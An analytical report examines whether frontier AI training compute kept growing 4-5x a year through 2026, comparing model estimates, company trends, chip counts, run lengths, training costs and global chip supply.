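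Such a run was physically possible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At 2.1e25 FLOP per run, that is 4.8e26 FLOP a month, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. In the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took, the site could do about 70 runs of that size, or one run of 1.5e27 FLOP.

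A company using the whole site for one training run from December 2025 could have reached 2.2e27 FLOP by late April 2026, more than four months before the 4x line from Gemini Ultra reached that level. So there were enough chips to match the projected rate, but companies also use their data centers for experiments and for serving customers, and a run that occupied the largest one for almost five months would have been very expensive.

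A completely hidden model of that size is less likely than a well-known one with no compute estimate. Mythos, Grok 5 and Gemini 4 are candidates. For the record to have grown 4x a year from Gemini Ultra until Astra's release, at least one of them would have to have used more than twice Epoch's compute figure for Astra, or about 1.7 times the guess for Mythos. If the projection starts from GPT-3 instead, 1.8e27 FLOP would have been enough, which is only slightly more than the rough calculation gives for Grok 5 on Blackwell chips.

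The next OpenAI run could be a clearer test. Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer. If OpenAI used all of them for four months, at 40% of the 16-bit speed of the chips that trained Astra, the total would be about 4e27 FLOP. The 4x line from Gemini Ultra reaches that total in February 2027, and the line from GPT-3 reaches it in April.

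## Whether the rate held for the best models and for each company, or only on average

Until mid-2025 the largest training runs grew about as fast as Epoch projected, but most of the best-performing models came from much smaller runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute for the best-performing models grew by less than 1.6x a year. GPT-6 Astra made up much of the difference in September 2026. Growth also varied between companies, and in 2025 only xAI's runs were large enough to keep the record for training compute in line with the projection.

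### The largest run and the best model

Epoch AI found that most leading models from the 2.5 years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than 3 times as much compute as GPT-4. A threefold increase over that time is 3^(1/2.5), or 1.55x a year, which doubles compute every 19 months. By Epoch's figures, the compute used in the largest runs grew 5x a year, doubling about every five months.

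The table compares some leading models with GPT-4. The last column gives the multiple that growth of 4x a year would have produced by each release date.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6e25 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
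| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | 1.6 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5e25 | 2.4 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | just under 1e27 | about 45 | 124 |

Claude Opus 4 is the only model before Astra that clearly exceeds the threefold mark, and its figure is mostly a guess. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Anthropic's Sonnet models and so probably took between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP to train. The low end would be only 2.4 times GPT-4's compute.

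Epoch imputed several of the other figures, those for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmark scores, which assumes that a model's score reveals its compute. Those figures therefore can't be used to test whether the best models got more performance from each FLOP than other models did. Epoch has no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its claim that o3 stayed under the threefold mark is a judgment about the model o3 was probably built on.

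Grok 4, which had the largest known training run of 2025, was nearly the best model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, it scores 147.4, behind OpenAI's o3-pro (148.8) but slightly ahead of o3 (146.8) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.2). The uncertainty ranges of all four overlap. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so Grok 4's gap to o3-pro equals about five weeks of progress.

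If o3 used less than 3 times GPT-4's compute, Grok 4 used at least eight times as much compute as o3 for a lead of 0.7 points. Andrew Lohn told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" while its competitors invested in better algorithms.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025. Epoch's median estimate of its training compute is about 5e25 FLOP, and the true figure is probably under 1e26. GPT-4.5, released five months earlier, used about 2.1e26 by Epoch's later estimate. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's training compute grew about 1.4x a year, or 1.9x if GPT-5 used 1e26. At 4x a year, GPT-5 would have used 5.9e26 FLOP, 12 times the median estimate, so estimation errors of the usual size can't explain the shortfall.

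Epoch AI attributes most of the drop to new methods that made post-training a more efficient use of extra compute than pre-training. Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 unit for post-training, which was the usual ratio until about September 2024. Tripling the post-training adds 2 units, while tripling the pre-training adds 200. Epoch judged that, with the new methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training. A company short of chips therefore had a reason to start with post-training.

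Epoch also estimated that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of about 10 without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. The factor of 10 is rough, because Epoch had little data and the saving depends on the benchmark.

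This explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why OpenAI chose a smaller model. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better one.

Epoch's explanation is that scaling up further would have required experiments OpenAI lacked the time and chips to run, or data it didn't have. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task takes more compute with a larger model, and good training tasks take a long time to design and collect.

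Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding than OpenAI's, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at that model. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model, and that from the company's perspective this was "a big disaster".

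A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, which would have matched the steps between earlier GPT generations, was not feasible in any case. It would have required about 800,000 H100s running for months, by You's calculation. Even the smallest cluster he thought could reach 1e27 FLOP would have taken up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users, and one estimate in the article was that serving users took 44% of its compute.

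Smaller models are cheaper to run, which may have mattered too. Epoch was unsure how much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller one to imitate it.

Epoch reached these explanations from outside OpenAI, and there was also a less favorable one. In late 2024, news reports said that larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough to justify the cost, and many people saw the weak reception of GPT-4.5 as confirmation. Either explanation would account for a small GPT-5, but if the problem was a temporary chip shortage, OpenAI's next major model should be much larger once the company has more chips.

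### The prediction for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5 and much more than GPT-5. Epoch reasoned that post-training could not keep using so little compute. By one estimate that Epoch cited, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training, at that rate it matches pre-training after eight months and is ten times as large after twelve. The whole run then takes 11 times as much compute as at the start. From then on, each tenfold increase in post-training increases the compute for the whole run almost tenfold, which no company could keep up for long.

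Epoch therefore expected the savings to run out within about a year, just as OpenAI's new data centers were opening. It said the prediction could fail if developers ran short of good pre-training data or of the simulated tasks that reinforcement learning requires.

The prediction was right. Axios reported that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest run yet, so no FLOP estimate is needed to conclude that the run was larger than GPT-4.5's. Astra also used more chips than the high end of Epoch AI's estimated range for GPT-4.5, and each chip was about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

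This result is strong evidence against the view that larger runs had stopped being worthwhile, since OpenAI would hardly have paid for one otherwise. It is weaker evidence about pre-training in particular, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the total compute divides between pre-training and later phases. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture, and said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment".

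Epoch's prediction was also easy to meet, because any run above 2.1e26 FLOP would have been enough. Epoch expected more broadly that training compute would return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". Astra only partly met this expectation. Thirteen months after GPT-5, it used almost 20 times as much compute, which is far faster growth than projected. But compared with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous largest run, compute grew about 2.8x a year. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4.5 would have reached 1.7e27 FLOP by Astra's release.

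You's suggestion to Transformer was that a hundredfold increase might be feasible every three years, or 4.6x a year. OpenAI's increase from GPT-4 to Astra was about 45-fold over three and a half years.

### Company by company

In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted separate growth rates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For each company, it used only models that ranked among that company's ten largest when they came out. It left out Anthropic, which was newer and had released too few models.

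| Company | Growth up to May 2024 | Interval | Later runs with a compute estimate | Growth between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.3x a year | 2.5x to 10.2x | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 3.0x a year |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9x a year | 3.8x to 6.1x | none larger than Gemini Ultra | unknown |
| Meta | 7.1x a year | 4.8x to 10.1x | Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Behemoth | 1.6x a year |
| Anthropic | no estimate | | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 6.3x a year |
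| xAI | no estimate | | Grok-2 to Grok 4 | 17-fold in 11 months |

The three fits only loosely supported the claim that training compute grew 4–5x a year at individual companies as well as across the field. OpenAI's interval is so wide that it includes the company's later growth of 3.0x a year. From GPT-4 to Astra, growth at the low end of the interval would have multiplied compute by 24, and growth at the high end by 3,200.

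OpenAI's rate also depends on which of its models count. Using only the flagship GPT models, Epoch found growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. It set this figure aside because there were only five models and a slowing trend would have fitted them better. Epoch was right to do so, since growth of 10.9x a year from GPT-4 would have reached about 8e28 FLOP by September 2026, more than 80 times the estimate for Astra.

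In 2024, Epoch tested whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration in the growth of Google's training compute and found no decisive evidence that it did. A trend line with a bend gave recent growth of 3.5x a year and one with a jump gave 5.2x, but neither predicted the compute of models left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced two months after releasing Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 1.6e25 FLOP, a third of Ultra's compute. Epoch AI concluded only that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra, now three years old, is therefore still Google's largest run with a specific compute estimate. At its earlier rate of 4.9x a year, the company would have reached 5.9e27 FLOP by December 2026, but no public evidence shows whether it came close.

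Meta's later growth rate depends almost entirely on which model it is measured from. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and the following April Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch estimated at 5.2e25 FLOP. That was only 37% more compute, or growth of 1.6x a year. But Llama 3.1 405B had used six times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta released three months before it. Measured from that smaller model, Meta's compute grew about eightfold in just under a year, faster than its trend. Epoch made its Behemoth estimate while Meta was still training the model, and it lists no compute figure for anything Meta built afterward.

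Anthropic's rate of 6.3x a year depends on the weak estimate for Claude Opus 4. Epoch's range for that model implies growth of 2.6x to 8.0x a year since Claude 3 Opus. If the guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos is right, growth continued at about 8x a year until April 2026, which would make Anthropic one of the fastest-growing developers.

Anthropic's compute spending also grew faster than OpenAI's, at 4x a year compared with 3x, according to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so a company's spending can rise quickly while its largest training run grows slowly.

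### The record without xAI

xAI had not released a single model when GPT-4 came out, and two years later it held the record. Without Grok-3 and Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025 would have been GPT-4.5. The table shows how the growth rate of the record changes when xAI's models are left out and GPT-4.5 takes their place.

| Measure | With xAI | Without xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Record on July 9, 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | 2.1e26 FLOP |
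| Growth from GPT-3 to that date | 4.3x | 3.6x |
| Growth from Gemini Ultra to that date | 4.3x | 2.5x |
| Line fitted to all records up to that date | 4.8x | 4.4x |
| Line fitted to all records up to GPT-6 Astra | 4.2x | 4.0x |
| Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra | 3.6x | 3.6x |

Without xAI, the forward test up to mid-2025 fails. Measured growth since Gemini Ultra drops from 4.3x to 2.5x a year, and no company other than xAI had a known run within the range that Epoch's rate implied. The two fitted lines change much less because they still include the steep rise from 2020 to 2023.

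The result also depends on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. With Epoch's first estimate, 6.4e25 FLOP, the line fitted to models up to July 2025, excluding xAI's, would rise only 3.6x a year. Claude Opus 4 would then have been the largest training run outside xAI, with three times Gemini Ultra's compute.

Removing xAI's models hardly changes the growth rate measured up to September 2026. Astra was larger than either Grok model, so growth from GPT-3 to Astra is the same with or without them. xAI's models did make the record reach a few times 1e26 FLOP earlier.

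The record has depended on one company more than once. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it had used 8.4 times as much compute as Google's PaLM, the largest known run outside OpenAI. Grok 4 used only 2.4 times as much as GPT-4.5, but OpenAI took almost 14 months to pass Grok 4, whereas Google took nine months to pass GPT-4.

Leaving out xAI's models also can't show what would have happened if the company had never existed. Its competitors might have bought some of the chips that went into its data center, or felt less pressure to build larger clusters.

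### Counting the models above a threshold

Developers other than the record holders have also trained very large models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and the others included models from Huawei, ByteDance and the oil company Aramco.

Most of these models used about as much training compute as GPT-4. Of the 25 with a compute figure, 19 used between 1.0e25 and 3.8e25 FLOP, and the top of that range is less than twice GPT-4's total. If compute had grown 4x a year since GPT-4, a typical large training run in mid-2025 would have used more than 20 times as much as GPT-4 did.

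Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would pass the next power of ten, 1e26 FLOP. Epoch first projected each year's largest training run, assuming growth of 4.6x a year. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest roughly as in the past, adjusted the number of models near the top, and randomly sampled future models from that distribution. Epoch also considered a low scenario, in which investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction, and a high scenario, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030.

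| Scenario | Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

With less than a month to go, only five models have estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's public list of models above 1e25 can't be used for an exact count, because in late November 2026 it still showed the same 33 models as in mid-2025, with only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above 1e26.

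The true number is almost certainly higher. Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5, Grok 5 and Gemini 4 are all plausible candidates, but Epoch hasn't published estimates for them. Counting all four brings the total to nine, about the number in the conservative scenario. Epoch counts each new training run only once, so later versions of the same model don't add to the total. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

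Secrecy accounts for much of the shortfall. The projection covers only notable models whose compute is known, which in 2023 was 44 out of 70. Epoch's extrapolations implied that this share would rise, to 61 out of 88 in 2025 and 140 out of 155 in 2030, but it appears to have fallen. In the 2026 audit of evidence behind AI forecasts, only eight of 27 closed systems had a compute figure. If that share applied to all notable models, about 13 of the expected 30 would have a known figure. This adjustment is crude because the audit's sample wasn't designed for it, but the count of five is still well below 13.

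Comparing the two thresholds at the same age leads to a similar conclusion. Developers released about 20 models above 1e25 FLOP within 22 months of GPT-4's release. Grok-3, the first known model above 1e26 FLOP, came out almost 22 months ago, and even the more generous count includes only nine models above that threshold. Far fewer companies seem to have followed the leaders this time, perhaps because a run of 1e26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

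### Did the trend hold or break?

The wording of the projection supports people who say the trend held, since it covered the largest models rather than the best ones. The largest training runs kept growing, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still gave a rate of 5x a year for the top five language models. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, also found that training compute had continued to rise, even though reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years.

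On this view, the small leading models of 2024 and 2025 were a temporary exception to the trend. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in a post quoted by Transformer that pre-training was only on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, said that people were declaring pre-training over before the new data centers had opened. OpenAI's return to a much larger training run with Astra fits both arguments.

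People track training compute because it helps predict what models can do. Sevilla and Roldán called it the best available predictor of broad capabilities. A reader relying on that would have expected the best models of 2025 to use 30 to 50 times GPT-4's compute, but they mostly used less than 3 times as much. Progress on tests still sped up, when a forecaster who knew only the leading models' training compute would have expected it to slow. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

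Counting the gains from reasoning methods as extra compute could reconcile the two views, but it would be too generous to the projection, because better algorithms had already been improving models for years on top of the growth in compute. If reasoning methods were worth a tenfold saving in pre-training, GPT-5's 5e25 FLOP was equivalent to about 5e26 FLOP under the older methods, close to the 5.9e26 that growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would have required.

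The evidence that the trend broke is much stronger for the best models between March 2023 and August 2025, but the break doesn't seem to have been permanent. The training compute of OpenAI's flagship models grew 3.0x a year from GPT-4 to Astra, which is below the projected range but about twice as fast as the growth for leading models up to 2025. It is unclear whether the same is true of other companies. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither has a public estimate of its training compute.

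Up to mid-2025, the 4–5x rate would have been a good guide for someone planning power plants or chip factories, who needs to know about the largest runs. It was a poorer guide for regulators, since a legal threshold of 1e26 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but probably not GPT-5, although Grok 4 was not markedly better.

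## What chips, run lengths and spending say about the growth rate

Another check on the 4–5x rate uses the inputs to a training run. A run's compute equals the number of chips × the speed of each chip × the training time × utilization, so multiplying the yearly growth factors of these four quantities gives the growth of compute. Since 2018 the product has been about 4x a year, which supports the bottom of the projected range. But about a third of that growth came from longer runs, which developers can't keep extending for many more years, and the world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than 4x a year.

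### Chips, speed and time

Epoch AI has measured three of the four quantities for models released since 2018 that ranked among the ten largest at release. It fitted a trend line to each quantity and calculated the ranges by bootstrapping.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
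| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| All three, multiplied for each model | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x | |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. With ln 1.53 for training time, the share is 33%.

Multiplying the three separate growth rates gives 3.6x a year. This is lower than the 4.27x in the table because each line uses a slightly different set of models, depending on what developers disclosed. Utilization may also explain some of the gap. It rose about 1.1x a year (90% interval 1.0x to 1.2x), which would bring the product to 4.0x, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

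The product and the direct fit agree partly because they share data. Epoch calculated some models' compute from their chips and training time, so multiplying those quantities for these models just recovers the original estimate. The breakdown is therefore better evidence about what drove the growth than about its rate.

Data on computing clusters are a more independent check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The systems' speed grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to early 2025 (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x), as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year. The speed of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year. If training time on those systems also grew 1.53x a year, the compute used in their largest runs would have grown about 4.1x a year. The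 dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Training time is the only one of these quantities with an obvious upper limit. Epoch AI found that it has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 language models that were each among the five largest at release.

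A developer can do more computing by starting earlier, but it then has to use older chips and older methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise for a developer with a fixed budget and deadline. If the run lasts L years, the developer gets L years of computing, but with the technology that was available L years before the deadline. The useful compute it gets for its money is proportional to

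L × e^(−gL)

where g is the combined rate at which hardware and algorithms improve. This is largest when L = 1/g.

The combined rate of improvement, g, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly improvements in hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI used 1.35x a year for hardware performance per dollar and 3x for algorithms, which gives g = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40. The best length for a training run is 1/g years, or about 8.6 months. A developer that trains for much longer loses to a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods.

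The estimated limit on training run length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues assumed much slower progress, about 1.7x a year, and got 14 to 15 months. Epoch's newer interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Runs can also go somewhat past the limit with little loss of useful compute. With the same inputs, a 12-month run gives only 6% less useful compute than an 8.6-month run, while an 18-month run gives 30% less. If developers were willing to train for a year, run lengths could keep growing 1.4x a year for about one more year.

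The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. Sevilla and colleagues noted that a company renting a small part of a large cloud should instead wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, but they often rent entire data centers, so their situation is probably closer to an owner's.

On Epoch's figures, the average trend reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute would grow only as fast as the other quantities:

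| Basis for the estimate | Growth with longer runs | Growth at a fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, since 2018 | 4.2x a year | 2.7x a year |
| Epoch's current 5x rate, with training time growing 1.4x | 5x a year | 3.6x a year |
| Five largest language models, since 2020 | 4.8x a year | 3.2x a year |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which calculated how much compute each model would have used if its hardware had run for one year. Only 19 models had enough data, and the interval for the 3.2x figure is wide, at 2.3x to 4.3x. All three estimates are below 4x a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but based on the figures since 2018, the number of chips in a run would have to grow 2.6x a year instead of 1.7x.

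This limit probably doesn't explain why the record grew so slowly between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Traced back from May 2027, the trend implies a run of about 4 months for GPT-4.5, which matches the middle of Epoch's range, and almost 7 months for Astra. The unofficial dates suggest that Astra's run lasted about 6 months, but Epoch's compute figure fits a run of 4 months or less.

OpenAI's hardware grew faster than the trend Epoch found. From GPT-4 to Astra, the number of chips went from a reported 25,000 to a little over 100,000, or 1.5x a year, and each chip became eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.8x a year. Together that is 2.7x a year, compared with Epoch's 2.4x for chips and speed since 2018. If Astra trained for 4 months, its run was barely longer than GPT-4's, and that alone explains why compute grew about 3x a year instead of 4x. If it trained for 6 months on the full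 cluster, compute grew about 3.4x a year.

### What training costs

Spending gives another estimate, because training compute equals the cost of training multiplied by the compute that a dollar buys. In the revised version of their study, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the ten largest models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The first version gave the same rate with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Both versions count the value that chips lose during the final training run, plus energy, and stop at the end of 2023.

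Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips gain 1.38x a year in performance per dollar. Multiplying this by the 2.4x annual growth in training costs gives compute growth of only 3.3x a year, well below the projection. One likely reason is that the 1.38x figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and misses the gains developers made by switching to faster, less precise formats. Another is that the costs of Google's TPU chips are uncertain. Excluding those chips, training costs grew 3.0x a year, which would imply compute growth of 4.1x.

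As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to Epoch's 5x for training compute. This doesn't independently confirm the rate, since estimates of cost and compute often start from the same chip-hours. Cost estimates for single runs are also very uncertain. In the first version of their study, Cottier and colleagues judged their estimates accurate only to within a factor of 3 to 4 for models trained on GPUs, and a factor of 5 for those trained on TPUs.

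GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, and Epoch estimated that Grok 4's cost $490 million, which implies growth of 2.9x a year. That rate is between 2.4x a year, which would have led to about $300 million by Grok 4's release, and 3.5x, which would have led to about $730 million.

Cottier and colleagues also projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1.4 billion. OpenAI used newer chips that probably provided more compute per dollar, perhaps twice as much, so the projection looks about right.

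Companies have to commit far more than this before training starts. Buying the chips behind GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times the cost of using them for the run. Pilz and colleagues estimated the cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion.

### The supply of chips

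Training compute has grown faster than the supply of hardware that makes it possible.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the five largest language models | 5x | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4.1x | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | as of November 2026 |
| Capacity of the largest data center | 3.3x | since August 2024 |
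| The world's total AI computing capacity | 3.3x | since 2022 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | as of November 2026 |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |

Sales of new capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5x a year since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that growth may have slowed further, but that the evidence was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations.

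Epoch AI's 3.3x figure describes growth in all existing capacity and still includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in total capacity will fall toward the same rate, because recent purchases make up most of the total. It was already close in November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that total capacity in 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6x in a year.

The leading AI companies have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

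Capacity grows faster than spending because chips improve. With OpenAI's spending growing 3x a year and chips gaining 1.35x to 1.49x in performance per dollar, its capacity would grow 4.1x to 4.5x a year. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 5.4x to 6.0x, but higher prices may have reduced that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May 2026.

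### How long a run can outgrow its owner

If a company's capacity grows 3x a year and its largest training run grows 5x, the run takes up 5/3, or 1.67 times, as much of the company's compute each year. This can continue only until the share reaches some maximum. The time it takes is

years = ln(maximum share / starting share) / ln(5/3)

Final training runs initially took about 5% of OpenAI's total compute. Denain and Wu estimated that these runs accounted for 9.6% of its spending on research compute in 2024, and Epoch found that research and serving users each took about half of its compute in 2025. The table shows how long the growth could last from a starting share of 5%.

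| Maximum share of the company's compute | Run 5x, capacity 3x | Run 5x, capacity 4x | Run 4x, capacity 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 25% (half of research compute) | 3.2 years | 7.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% (all research compute) | 4.5 years | 10 years | 8.0 years |
| 100% (no research or users) | 5.9 years | 13 years | 10 years |

The lower rows are unrealistic, because a company that stopped doing experiments would soon have no new methods to use in its final runs. Denain and Wu found that two smaller Chinese companies also used most of their research compute for things other than final runs, which took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax (12.2% without its video models). If OpenAI raised the share it uses for final runs from 9.6% to MiniMax's 22.6%, its largest run could grow 5x a year for 1.7 years while its capacity grew 3x a year.

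In September 2025, Epoch AI similarly expected growth in companies' total compute to slow, but thought they might still increase training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their compute for training.

These shares measure spending, and experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Final runs therefore probably account for more than 5% of the arithmetic, which leaves less room for their share to grow.

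Demand from users further reduces the room for final training runs to grow faster than total compute. Research took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and only about half in 2025. If that share fell to 30%, final runs would have to take a much larger part of the research compute. With final runs growing 5x a year and total compute growing 3x, the fall would use up one year of the room shown in the table.

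xAI shows what a company can do by concentrating its chips on training. At the end of 2025 it had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of OpenAI's capacity, but it had set the last two records. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours equal 14% of what the 200,000 chips in Colossus could supply in a year. The share for GPT-4.5 was about 5%, using the middle estimate for its run and OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024. A company can make up ground this way, but it can't keep multiplying its share.

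OpenAI doesn't seem to have used a larger share of its computing capacity to train GPT-6 Astra. A 4-month run on 100,000 of its newest chips would use about 720 million H100-hours, again about 5% of what the company's capacity at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. A 6-month run would use 7%. The true share was probably lower, because OpenAI kept adding chips during 2026. This is consistent with training compute growing 2.8x a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra while the company's total capacity grew about 4x a year.

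### Would scaling slow after GPT-5?

An early argument for a slowdown was based on electricity. In 2024, the largest data centers used around 100 to 150 megawatts. If GPT-5 took ten times as many GPUs as GPT-4, it would need about 250 megawatts, and another tenfold increase would require a site of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts. If building one took four years, the number of GPUs in the largest run could grow only 1.8x a year after GPT-5. But developers could split a run between several data centers, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4.5.

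Companies built the large sites sooner than this argument assumed. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis now has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 15 times that of the largest site in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A run that used all of Colossus 2 for the next four months, at 40% utilization, would reach about 6e27 FLOP, slightly above a trend of 4x a year starting from Gemini Ultra, though xAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

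So the forecast of slower growth was partly right, but for the wrong reason. GPT-5 was much smaller than the argument assumed because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, and the record for training compute then grew only 1.8x a year from Grok 4 to Astra. Limited electricity did not cause either outcome. OpenAI's entire fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 7e27 operations in four months, and just under a third of that computation would have put Astra on the line for 4x annual growth.

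Epoch AI had similarly argued in September 2025 that companies had kept building data centers while their training runs lagged behind, so run sizes could catch up quickly once developers had a use for more compute. Astra partly supports this, since it used far more compute than GPT-5 but still fell short of the earlier trend, and OpenAI could have made it larger.

The weakness in Epoch's argument is that the extra chips were already running experiments and serving about a billion users. The rise in rental prices suggests that companies wanted more chips than they could get. A larger training run has to be worth more to a company than the other uses of those chips. The extra chips make a return to 4x a year physically possible, but they are a poor basis for predicting one.

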